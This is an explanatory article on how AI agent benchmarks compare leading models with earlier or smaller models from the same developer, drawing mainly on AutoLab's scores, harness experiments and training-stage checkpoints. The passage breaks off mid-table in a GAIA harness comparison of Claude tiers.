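# Comparing AI agents with earlier and smaller models from the same developer

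## What an ablation set of models is

An ablation set is a group of earlier or smaller AI models that researchers test alongside the leading models from the same developers. Researchers use the term in benchmarking AI agents, where a study usually ranks a main set of one leading model per company. Adding a company's previous release, or the cheaper model it sells next to its best one, lets researchers ask how much of the score came with the new generation or the larger size.

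### Agents, harnesses and runs

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs an action, such as a shell command or a file edit. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that the work is finished or when it reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

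The harness is the ordinary software in that loop. It holds the opening instructions, the list of tools, the rule for what to keep when the record of past steps grows too long for the model to read, and the conditions for stopping. Some papers call it a scaffold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes this "agent harness" from an "evaluation harness", which hands out tasks, records every step and grades the results. "Harness" alone nearly always means the agent harness.

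An agentic benchmark is a collection of tasks for agents, with a fixed rule for scoring them. A run, also called a rollout, trial or trajectory, is one attempt by one model at one task. Graders generally check the result of the agent's work and ignore what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

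Two runs of the same model on the same task can have very different results, because a model's output involves some randomness and an early difference affects everything after it. Careful researchers therefore repeat each task several times. The protocol is everything about the test except the model (tasks, harness, budget, number of attempts, feedback, scoring), and a comparison of two models means little unless both were tested under the same protocol.

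### Ablation in the strict sense

In a strict ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, keep the rest the same and measure how much performance drops. Suppose an agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks when it can write reminders to itself in a notes file. The researchers remove the file but keep the same model, tasks and time limit, and the agent now solves 48. The file helped this agent solve about 12 more tasks, though that number could vary by chance between runs. A model that could fit the whole task in its context might do just as well without the file.

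The word "ablation" comes from the Latin for "carried away" and came to computing through medicine. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) explains that in neuroscience, ablation means removing or destroying tissue to learn what it did, and that researchers have done this for over two hundred years. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to technical systems in the 1970s, in a tutorial on programs that understand speech. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) summarises his argument that even people who engineer a complex system do not always understand what each part contributes, and removing parts is a practical way to find out.

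An ablation requires the system to keep working to some degree without the removed part. If the system fails completely, the experimenter learns only that the part was necessary. For brittle systems, researchers instead swap in a cruder part, such as an exhaustive search in place of a clever one, and compare the results. This is a substitution rather than an ablation, and it is closer to how older models are used in agent benchmarks.

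The term "ablation" is used much more loosely now than it was by Newell. In deep learning, according to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, it covers a wide range of experiments that aim to show better performance or efficiency, including experiments that don't remove anything.

### AutoLab's tasks and scoring

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "ablation" in the loose sense, and a block of rows in its results table is headed "Ablation Set". AutoLab is a benchmark of 36 long optimisation tasks. In each one, the agent starts with a program that works, but poorly, and has to improve it within a time limit. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up low-level software, such as sorting, encryption or text search. Ten are puzzles that depend on a single insight, seven involve training, tuning or serving machine-learning models, and four involve speeding up code on graphics processors.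 Time limits range from 2 hours for the smallest puzzles to 12 hours for the longest model-training tasks. Within the limit, the agent can edit, run and time its program as often as it likes. The final grade is based on test inputs that the agent never sees.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and rest on two anchors: the baseline program that the agent receives, and a reference solution that a human expert wrote and the agent cannot read. On 21 of the tasks, mostly those about speed, the formula is logarithmic:

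score = ½ × log(baseline ÷ result) ÷ log(baseline ÷ reference)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off, and no credit at all until the agent beats the baseline (two of these tasks require a minimum margin). One task, an attention kernel in the C language, shows how this works. The baseline takes 0.75 seconds and the reference 0.10, a speed-up of 7.5 times. An agent that matches the reference scores 0.5. To score 1.0 it would need the square of that speed-up, about 56 times. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's entry, reported a time of 18 milliseconds in its best run, which the formula turns into roughly 0.93.

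The other 15 tasks use a straight line between the anchors. One asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 inputs in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The baseline needs 80 and the reference 60, so an agent that gets down to 65 scores 0.75, and one that reaches 60 scores 1.0. (Two tasks that count a model's parameters put the upper anchor at zero parameters, so the reference there falls a little short of full marks.)

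Both details affect how to interpret a difference between two models' scores. Matching the human expert earns 0.5 on some tasks and 1.0 on others. An agent that matched the expert on all 36 tasks would average about 0.7, so an overall score of 0.5 does not mean "half as good as the expert". The same gain in score can also represent very different amounts of engineering, depending on the task. On the attention task, a gain of 0.1 means the code runs about 1.5 times faster. On a signal-processing task in the Rust language, where the reference is 10,000 times faster than the baseline, the same gain requires a speed-up of more than six times. A newer model's average gain over an older one combines these unequal improvements.

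Xu and colleagues ran every model three times on every task. Avg@3 is the mean of the three scores, averaged over tasks. Best@3 uses the highest score instead of the mean. All 17 models used the same harness, terminus-2, because the most impressive earlier demonstrations of this kind of work had depended on harnesses built around a particular model, which made it hard to tell what the model had contributed.

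### The two sets of models

The main set has 11 models, one from each developer, and the ablation set has six.

| Developer | Main set | Ablation set |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo V2 Pro, MiMo V2.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
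| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | none |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | none |
| Tencent | Hunyuan 3 Preview | none |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | none |

The models in the right-hand column are separate products, not copies of other models with something removed. Between releasing Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, for example, Moonshot AI may have changed the training data, the training method and much else that outsiders cannot list. Any difference in score reflects all of these changes together, so the comparison is less controlled than the word "ablation" literally implies.

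The name is partly justified if we treat the agent as the system and the model and harness as its two parts. Swapping K2.6 for K2.5 inside terminus-2 is then a traditional substitution experiment, and a fairly clean one if the rest of the protocol stays the same. It measures how the swap affects the agent, but it can't show whether the effect comes from, say, more data or a better training method. To find that out, someone has to train the model twice, with and without the ingredient. Developers can do this, but benchmark researchers can't if they only have access to finished models over the internet.

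The smaller models in AutoLab are still large. Xu and colleagues left out open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) with fewer than 200 billion parameters, because they judged the tasks too hard for them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The two models they single out as small, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo V2.5, have under 400 billion parameters. The exclusion is sensible, since a model that scores near zero on every task reveals little about the effect of size, but it means that AutoLab's results do not extend to a model that fits on a laptop.

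The ablation set contains no model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, the four companies whose entries the paper classes as proprietary. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the benchmark with an Avg@3 of 0.68, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50, but AutoLab has no data on whether the previous version also led. It also has no data on whether GPT-5.4, at 0.36, was better or worse than OpenAI's previous model. Tencent and Zhipu AI also have only one model each, and DeepSeek's two models differ in size, not generation. The evidence on gains between generations therefore comes only from Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi.

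The paper also reports less about the six extra models. It gives task-by-task scores, a study of failed runs and figures on how much scores vary between runs only for the 11 models in the main set. For the ablation set it gives only averages, overall and for each of the four task categories, so readers can't tell from the printed tables which tasks account for a newer model's gain.

### What the second set is for

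The main use of an ablation set is to measure generation gains. A generation gain is the newer model's score minus the older model's on the same tasks under the same protocol. Xu and colleagues measured it for four pairs of models and found modest gains in three and a drop for Qwen. The same subtraction can compare models of different sizes within one generation. On AutoLab, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.37 and the much larger V4 Pro averaged 0.38, so a buyer might doubt that the larger model is worth choosing for this kind of work.

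Researchers can also use the extra models for side experiments that would cost too much on the leading ones. When Xu and colleagues tested whether a different harness changes the scores, two of their four test models came from the ablation set. They don't give cost as the reason, but the difference is large. Under one of the harnesses, a run cost about 7 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash and about two dollars with Kimi K2.6. The risk of testing on cheaper models is that a change that helps a weaker model may do nothing for a stronger one.

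Running an ablation set also takes a lot of time and computation. AutoLab has 36 tasks and runs each model three times on every task, so each added model means another 108 runs, many of them hours long. The evaluation took 2,544 hours of clock time and 8.6 billion tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. This is probably part of why ablation sets stay small, and why many benchmarks instead publish a leaderboard with a single model per developer.

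A leaderboard like that is often enough for choosing a model, but it is poorly suited to studying progress. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 0.18 apart, and they come from companies that differ in data, computing power, methods and release dates. The ranking doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to each of these. Comparing two models from the same company removes some of these differences.

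An ablation set can also change how the leaderboard looks. Kimi K2.5, an older model that a one-per-developer ranking would have dropped, averaged 0.40 on AutoLab and outscored six of the 11 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. "Leading" describes a model's place in its own company's range, which can be a weak guide to its score on a given benchmark. Xu and colleagues attribute the low places of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 mainly to their tendency to stop early, with most of the time limit unused, and doubt that the two models lack the ability.

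## Choosing the models, and what each pair can isolate

The generation gain is a difference between two scores, so its definition has to fix everything except the model. Write Y(m, h, b, t) for the expected score of model m on task t when the model runs in harness h with inference budget b (the tokens, time or money it may spend on one run). "Expected" means the average over a very large number of runs. Over N tasks, the generation gain is

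G(h, b) = (1/N) × Σₜ [ Y(new, h, b, t) − Y(old, h, b, t) ]

with the same h and b in both terms. Nobody can observe Y directly, so researchers estimate it from a few runs. From AutoLab's three runs per task, Xu and colleagues got averages of 0.46 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.40 for Kimi K2.5, which puts the estimated gain at 0.06.

The generation gain G for a pair of models can change with the harness, the budget and the choice of tasks. On AutoLab's 15 tasks about speeding up low-level software, Kimi's average rose from 0.37 to 0.52. It rose slightly on the ten puzzles (0.45 to 0.48) and fell slightly on the seven machine-learning tasks (0.46 to 0.42) and the four graphics-processor tasks (0.28 to 0.25). The changes across these other 21 tasks nearly cancel, so the software tasks account for the whole gain. If AutoLab weighted each category equally instead of each task, the gain would shrink to about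 0.03.

### Why the gain belongs to the whole release

Between two releases, a developer may change any of these:

- The pre-training data, the enormous collection of text from which a model first learns by predicting what comes next. More code in that collection can help an agent that writes software.
- The model's size and internal design.
- Post-training, in which the developer teaches the finished predictor to follow instructions, usually by showing it good answers and then rewarding attempts that succeed.
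- Training in tool use. A model that has practised with a command line sends fewer malformed commands. Some developers now mix records of agents at work into pre-training as well.
- Context length, the amount of text the model can read at once. With a longer context, an agent can keep more of its own earlier steps in view.
- Safeguards, which can lead a new model to refuse a task that the old one attempted.

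Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives only the combined effect of the changes between them, and dividing the credit is hard even for the developer. Suppose a developer changes the data and the post-training together, and the score rises from 40 to 55. Dividing up the 15 points requires building and testing two more models, one with only the new data and one with only the new post-training. Say they score 42 and 45. The new data then adds 2 points under the old post-training (40 to 42) but 10 under the new post-training (45 to 55). Likewise, the new post-training adds 5 points with the old data and 13 with the new. Because each change makes the other more useful, even all four scores don't give a unique answer to how much of the gain came from data. With six changes that a developer can each make or leave out, there are 64 possible models, and the public has access to only two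 of them.

A drop in score is just as hard to interpret. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored about 0.1 lower on AutoLab than Qwen 3.5 Plus, but some of Alibaba's changes may still have helped. Xu and colleagues place the newer model among those that often used up the time limit without submitting anything. That problem alone could outweigh improvements elsewhere, though the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

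None of this matters much to someone deciding whether to upgrade. They have to take the whole release, so its combined effect is the right thing to measure. But that measurement isn't enough for a researcher to explain why the new model is better.

### Types of pair

A generation pair is an older and a newer model of the same product tier from one developer. The two may be adjacent releases or have others between them. A size pair is a larger and a smaller model from the same developer and generation. Researchers can also change generation and size together by comparing a new small model with an old large one.

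| Pair | Example | Question it answers | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent generations | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | What did the latest release add? | All the changes in the release arrive together |
| Distant generations | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | How far has the developer come over a longer period? | The test conditions may suit only the newer model |
| Size pair | MiMo V2.5 and V2.5 Pro | What does the larger model add at one point in time? | The two may differ in training as well as size |
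| New small against old large | MiMo V2.5 and V2 Pro | Has a cheaper model caught up with the earlier flagship? | Generation and size change together, often with opposite effects |

Comparing Xiaomi's three models in AutoLab addresses three of these questions. MiMo V2 Pro averaged 0.37, the newer V2.5 Pro averaged 0.45, and the smaller V2.5 averaged 0.34. The generation gain within the Pro tier is therefore 0.08, and the size gap within the new generation is 0.11. Because the size gap was larger than the generation gain, the new small model finished 0.03 behind the old Pro model. A study that tested only those two models might have concluded that the new generation brought no improvement.

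Distant pairs can reveal changes in the kinds of mistakes models make. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and Nova 1 Pro and Nova 2 Pro from Amazon. The agents could make any number of tool calls to search for customers, products, orders and support tickets. A language model judged the results against detailed, human-written rubrics.

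GPT-4o made some basic errors. Asked for high-priority tickets, it entered "high" in the status field instead of the priority field. On the same task, Nova 1 Pro entered the loyalty tier "gold" as a customer's ID number. GPT-5's recorded mistakes are subtler. Asked to find tickets that belonged under "returns", it retrieved all the relevant ones, including a message from a parent who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, but it didn't recognize that a refund for a delivered package is a return. Ritchie and colleagues sort such failures into five levels, from lowest to highest: tool use, planning, adapting to surprises, keeping track of facts, and common sense. Weaker models mostly failed at the two lowest levels and stronger ones at the two highest. The individual errors are only examples, and GPT-5's come from different tasks than GPT-4o's, so they can't show how often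 each type of failure occurred.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were released about four months apart, but they are not adjacent versions because OpenAI released GPT-5.1 between them. The two Nova models are adjacent versions released a year apart. The number of releases between two models is therefore a poor guide to the time between them, and a study should give both.

GPT-5.2 did best in the study, although it still failed about 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored more than 10 percentage points above all the other models, including GPT-5. Some of GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 may come from the settings, because Ritchie and colleagues list GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, meaning that it thought for longer before acting, and list no such setting for GPT-5. They argue that Nova 2 Pro's improvement over Nova 1 Pro suggests that targeted training can fix weaknesses in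 basic skills. That may be true, but comparing two finished products can't establish it, because Amazon could have got the same improvement from a larger model or better data.

### Why a small model is rarely a shrunken copy

A size pair would isolate the effect of size if a developer trained the same design at two sizes, on the same data and with the same methods. Researchers train such pairs for experiments, but commercial models seldom meet these conditions. Developers sell small models for speed and low cost, and may train them separately on a different mix of data.

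Developers may also use distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can pick up habits that it might not have learned from raw text alone, so the gap between the two depends on how well the teaching worked as well as on size. Distillation also complicates the comparison between a new small model and an old large one. If the student learned from the newest flagship, its teacher was better than the old model, so the student outperforming the old model doesn't show that size no longer matters.

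A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number active for each token. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token, so developers quote both numbers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, while Qwen3.5-9B, from the same family, uses all 9 billion. The first takes up more memory and the second does more computation per token, so which one is "larger" depends on which of these matters to the reader.

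Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, used versions of these two models as a size pair. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the 35-billion-parameter model solved 34.2 percent of tasks per attempt, compared with 21.9 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model. In a different harness, the gap fell from 12.4 points to 6.3.

Outsiders don't know the size of many leading models. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, gives parameter counts where it can in its comparison tables, but marks every Claude, GPT and Gemini model as "undisclosed". Outsiders can therefore compare these developers' tiers by price, but not by parameter count. A tier's size can also change between generations. DeepSeek V4 Flash has under 400 billion parameters according to Xu and colleagues, while the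 NorthCUA tables list the later V4.1 Flash at 552 billion, so comparing the two tests a large increase in size as well as a change in generation.

The NorthCUA project shows that training can change how much a larger model helps. It trained Nano (9 billion parameters), Mini (35 billion) and Pro (397 billion) from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. Partway through training, Nano scored 68.7 percent and Mini 68.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks. After one more stage, Mini scored 83.3 percent and Nano 76.1 percent. A researcher with only the earlier versions would have found no benefit from Mini's larger size.

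### Comparisons that isolate one stage of training

Developers can save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. Testing the checkpoints from just before and just after one training stage removes most of the other differences between the models, because their size, design and earlier training are the same.

Long-horizon supervised fine-tuning was the stage that separated Nano from Mini. The NorthCUA team collected records of agents completing long software tasks, kept those whose results passed automatic checks, and trained the models to imitate them. The gains were largest on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long tasks with many dependent requirements. An agent can earn partial credit for meeting some of a task's requirements, but it must meet all of them to complete the task.

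| Model | Partial score before | Partial score after | Gain in points | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 24.2% | 40.9% | 16.7 | 0.9% to 12.0% |
| Mini | 25.6% | 46.3% | 20.7 | 2.8% to 18.5% |
| Pro | 30.6% | 63.6% | 33.0 | 9.3% to 27.3% |

This is strong evidence that the stage as a whole helped. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* acknowledges that this evidence doesn't show which part of the stage was responsible, because the difference includes both the selection of data and the extra optimisation. To find out whether careful selection mattered, the team would need another model given the same amount of extra training on unselected records.

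Larger models don't always gain more from this kind of training, though the table might suggest they do. On WebArena-Verified, a set of 812 tasks on websites, Nano gained 9.2 points, Mini 2.6 and Pro 0.5. Pro started at 69.1 percent and Nano at 54.9, so Pro may have had fewer easy tasks left to solve. The effect of even a single training stage therefore varies, and a gain measured on one model or benchmark can't be assumed to hold for another.

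In the next stage, the models practised on live tasks and learned from their own successes and failures. The team tested them before and after this stage with the same tasks, tools, screen settings and step limit. Partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose by 4.7 points for Nano, 3.8 for Mini and 3.2 for Pro. Mini's share of fully completed tasks stayed at 18.5 percent, so its gain came from getting further into tasks it still failed to finish.

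#### Testing models before post-training

Another way to narrow down what differs between two models is to test the base model, which is the model after pre-training and before post-training. Until recently few people tried this with agent tasks, because a base model only continues text and hasn't learned to follow instructions. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) judged it infeasible, so in *APTBench* they turned records of successful agents into quiz questions, such as choosing the best next step from a list. They had good reason to want something better than the usual tests, because six base models scored within two points of each other on a popular general-knowledge test, while their post-trained versions were 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

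Some of the same researchers then found a method, called ASAP, for running the full tasks with base models. It presents the work as a document to continue, in which a note of the agent's thinking is followed by a command, the computer's output, and then the next note. Base models are trained on a lot of text like this. The document opens with three steps that an instruction-tuned model took on the same task, and the researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution. Every base model gets the same opening and continues alone for up to 30 steps. The harness allows one short hint if the model tries to submit before editing anything, and another if it keeps repeating an action.

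The Qwen comparison is unusually informative because Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B come from successive generations but have similar total sizes and each use about 3 billion parameters at a time. The older base model solved 7.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt, and the newer one solved 34.2 percent, so there was a large gain before post-training began. Developers can include agent records in pre-training data, so the gain may not have come from ordinary text.

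The ASAP researchers trained a base model of their own in five stages and tested it along the way. Its success rate rose from 10.2 percent at the end of stage 2 to 27.3 percent at the end of stage 3. In stage 3 they introduced records resembling agents' work, but they also raised the context length used in training from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, and they point out that the increase reflects both changes. Comparing a checkpoint two-thirds of the way through stage 3 with the one at the end is cleaner, because only more of the same training separates them. Between those two checkpoints, the score rose from 23.0 to 27.3 percent, while an average of conventional pre-training tests moved by only 0.09 points.

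The difference between a base model's score and its post-trained version's score reflects a change of protocol as well as of model, because the base models ran under ASAP and the post-trained ones in an ordinary agent harness. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 34.2 to 49.4 percent and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 from 37.7 to 74.0. These figures suggest that two models can be nearly level before post-training and far apart after it, but the researchers call this part of their results descriptive only.

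#### Development versions are not automatically an ablation

A developer's internal versions of a model may not be a controlled series, even if they look like one. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a model that answers questions and plans actions for robots. Its developers improved it over six rounds of revising the data and retraining. One of its skills is pointing to the right spot in an image, such as a place to put down a cup. The starting model scored 35.3 on this skill, and the released model scored 67.1.

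The revised data may not be the only cause of the rise. The developers warn that they also changed the training budget, the balance of examples, the coordinate format and the scoring rules between rounds. When the rules changed, they re-scored only the two most recent trainings, so scores from distant rounds may not be comparable. They also restarted round 4 from the pre-trained model after removing contaminated data, and began round 6 from round 4's checkpoint rather than round 5's. They exclude round 3 from their claims because of the contamination. The difference in scores between consecutive rounds therefore often has no clear meaning.

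The same project includes a much better comparison. The developers took two copies of one ancestor model and gave the first a single pass of post-training on the final data. The second went through all six rounds, with five times as much post-training, and finished on the same data. Across twelve benchmarks, the single-pass model averaged 60.00 and the six-round model 60.09. Once the final data existed, the earlier rounds added almost nothing to the average, but they did change the mix of skills. The six-round model scored 30.0 against 25.0 on EB-ALFRED, a test of household tasks in which the agent acts and gets feedback, but did worse at planning an entire task at once. *ABot-ER* still can't separate the effect of the order of the rounds from the effect of the amount of training, because both differed.

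### Getting hold of the old model

Most benchmark researchers have no checkpoints, so they use the models that developers sell through an API, an online interface that takes requests from other programs. The model name in a request may refer to a dated snapshot, which the developer intends to keep fixed, or to an alias, which the developer sometimes moves to a newer version. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o under its plain name and under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A researcher who uses the alias in March and again in June may be testing two different models. If the alias for the older model moves to the newer model in the pair, the measured generation gain will be near zero because the researcher is comparing the newer model with itself.

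OpenAI and Anthropic withdraw dated snapshots of older models from their APIs on a published schedule, and after that nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Researchers then usually copy the old model's score from an earlier paper, but this gives up the common protocol, so the result no longer fits the definition of a generation gain. It's much safer to run the old model while it is still available and keep complete records of every run, including the exact model name and date. Open-weight models avoid the problem if someone keeps the files, although running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes expensive hardware.

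When the models are run also matters. Ritchie and colleagues ran their first nine models in November 2025 and added newly released ones in December. A change in the simulated shop, the judging model or the hosting between those months would have affected only the newer model in some pairs. Interleaving runs of the old and new models over the same days guards against this, and costs nothing extra if both are available.

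Results can also differ because of the host, the company whose computers run the model. AutoLab ran Kimi K2.5 through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and K2.6 through Cloudflare, but used the same host for both models in each of the other three generation pairs. Hosts of open-weight models can choose different hardware, limits on answer length, and numerical precision. Storing parameters with fewer digits saves memory but sometimes slightly reduces quality. The estimated Kimi gain of 0.06 therefore includes any effect of changing hosts.

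Speed matters particularly because AutoLab limits the wall-clock time for each task. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before each action and has two hours. Even before counting the time spent running code, it has time for about 21 actions at 60 tokens per second and about 10 at 30 tokens per second. The same model could therefore seem more persistent on a faster host.

Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on one of the puzzles, which involves rewriting a small program for an imaginary processor. All three of its runs ended after 2 to 11 steps and scored zero. Xu and colleagues attribute this to extremely long chains of reasoning, and they may well be right, but how soon a run reaches the time limit also depends on the host's speed. If K2.6 had matched GLM-5's score of 0.97 on that puzzle, its overall average would have been 0.027 higher, which is almost half of its measured gain over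 K2.5. Logging tokens per second for every run would let readers judge how much the host contributed to a timeout.

### Avoiding a weak predecessor

A researcher can make almost any new model look impressive by comparing it with a poor older one. This can happen by accident, because the older model that is cheap or still online may also be unusually bad. Setting a few rules for choosing models before anyone sees the results makes this less likely.

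- Choose the predecessor by release date and product tier. For MiMo V2.5 Pro that means V2 Pro, which gives a gain of 0.08. Using the smaller V2.5 would give 0.11 and pass off part of a size difference as progress.
- If there are several reasonable predecessors, test and report them all, or compare the new model with the best of them. Picking the lowest score exaggerates the gain even when the candidates are equally good. With three equally good candidates and a typical chance error of 0.03 in each average, the lowest will on average be about 0.025 too low.
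- Prefer a finished release to a preview, and give the old model the best settings that its developer offered, provided they fit within the shared budget. An old model at its default effort against a new one at maximum effort is a test of two settings as well.
- If the direct predecessor has gone offline, say so and label the substitute as a distant pair. Otherwise readers will take two generations of improvement for one.
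- Keep every pair that met the rule, including the ones that got worse. Without Qwen, all of AutoLab's generation pairs would have shown a gain.

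## Keeping the harness the same

The definition of a generation gain requires both models to run in the same harness but doesn't specify which one. Xu and colleagues ran every model in a common harness, terminus-2. The alternative is to run each model in its native harness, the software that its developer built or tuned for it, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex for OpenAI's.

If both versions run in a common harness, a change in software can't explain a difference in their scores, though the harness may still suit one version better. If each version runs in its native harness, it gets software that fits it, and customers can see how much the whole product has improved. But the model and the harness then change together, so readers can't tell from the score which of them helped.

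### How a common harness can suit one version

Harnesses often contain assumptions about the models that existed when they were written. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran into this while building shared software for testing many agents on many benchmarks. OpenAI had removed the "stop" option from o3 and o4-mini, which broke several harnesses that relied on it. The library the team used to send requests to different companies' models also didn't support GPT-5's reasoning at first. Faults like these mostly hurt the newer model. They are easy to miss because a harness can fail silently and produce a low score that seems to come from a weak model.

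A harness can also suit the newer model better. Researchers who write their prompts while watching the newest model fail will fix its problems and may never notice the older model's. The amount of tuning matters too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

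Even a shared tool may differ between models. In Starace's experiment, web searches went to the model provider's search service where one existed. He also had to patch the testing software before Gemini could use that service alongside its other tools. Two versions from one developer will often share a search service, but a researcher should check that they do.

### Interaction between model and harness

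An interaction means that the newer model's gain over the older one depends on the harness. To see one, researchers need at least four scores, one for each model in each of two harnesses. The numbers in this invented example are percentages of tasks solved.

| | Harness A | Harness B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| New model | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Generation gain | 10 | 0 | −10 |

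The new model is 10 points better in harness A and no better in harness B. The interaction is the gain in B minus the gain in A. With the budget held constant and each Y averaged over the tasks,

I = [Y(new, B) − Y(old, B)] − [Y(new, A) − Y(old, A)] = 0 − 10 = −10

If the old model scored 42 in harness B and the new one 62, the gain would double to 20 points. If they scored 60 and 54, the new model would be 6 points behind. If B raised both scores by 15, to 55 and 65, the gain would stay at 10 and the interaction would be zero. A harness can therefore change both scores a lot without affecting the comparison between them.

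Now suppose that A is the old model's native harness and B is the new model's. The developer reports a 15-point rise, from 40 for the old product to 55 for the new one. Dividing the credit between the model and the harness is as hard as dividing it between new data and new post-training. The new model accounts for 10 of the 15 points if we use its gain in A, and none if we use its gain in B. The two reported scores alone aren't enough to calculate either gain.

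Some interactions come from the scoring scale. If harness B makes nearly every task solvable, both models will score close to 100 and the new model's gain will shrink, even if it is much more capable on harder work. A ceiling like this is worth checking for before concluding that B suits the old model.

### AutoLab's harness experiment

Xu and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses on 25 AutoLab tasks (the 15 on low-level software and the ten puzzles). The harnesses were terminus-2, pi-mono and a modified mini-swe-agent.

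| Model | pi-mono | terminus-2 | Modified mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.21–0.27 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

(The terminus-2 column averages the published scores for these 25 tasks. The mini-swe-agent figures for GPT-5.4 and MiMo V2.5 add the reported changes, −0.03 and +0.20, to that column.)

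GPT-5.4 came first in pi-mono and last in mini-swe-agent. Kimi K2.6 went from 0.29 behind it to 0.27 ahead. Two people who each saw results from only one harness could have confidently reached opposite conclusions about which company had the better model.

Xu and colleagues suggest that mini-swe-agent most helps models that are weaker at one-shot reasoning, because it lets them reach by trial and error what a stronger reasoner would get right in one pass. This explanation fits GPT-5.4 and MiMo V2.5, but it fits Kimi K2.6 less well, because Kimi had the highest default score of the four models and still gained about 0.13, as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

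The instructions also differed between the harnesses. The original mini-swe-agent was meant mainly for editing code in patches, and models that used it on AutoLab tended to submit too early. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. It tells the model to act as an aggressive performance engineer and to keep optimising after its first success until it has used a meaningful part of its budget or matched the reference solution. AutoLab's scores depend heavily on persistence, so this prompt could account for much of the improvement. Running terminus-2 with the same prompt would have tested that.

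Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low rank on the main leaderboard mostly to stopping early, so it is odd that a prompt discouraging this didn't raise its score. Either the model still stopped too soon or the extra work didn't help, and the averages don't show which.

Spending also differed greatly between the harnesses. A run with Kimi K2.6 cost about $0.40 in pi-mono and $2.05 in mini-swe-agent, mainly because the model did more rounds of work in mini-swe-agent before it finished. Spending can also differ between two models in the same harness, so what looks like a good fit between a model and the harness may partly reflect higher spending.

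The experiment's four models come from four different developers, so it can't show whether the gain from one generation to the next depends on the harness. AutoLab compared all four of its generation pairs only in terminus-2. In that harness, Kimi K2.6 beat K2.5 by about 0.10 on these 25 tasks, while changing the harness changed K2.6's score by up to 0.43. If K2.5 had gained 0.20 from mini-swe-agent, as MiMo V2.5 did, K2.6's lead in that harness would have been only about 0.04. Testing K2.5 in the two alternative harnesses would have taken 150 more runs.

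### Three Claude tiers in three harnesses

Starace ran a larger experiment on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. He registered his predictions before collecting data. He used five models and 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts at each question in each harness. Reasoning modes were off throughout. The three harnesses organise the work differently:

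- In ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting in a single loop.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner writes a short list of steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends the work back.
- In planner-then-executor, the model first writes a whole plan without using any tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

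Starace asked whether stronger Claude models depend less on the harness. He expected they would, because a capable model should need less help from the software around it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Level and model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 48 | 23 |
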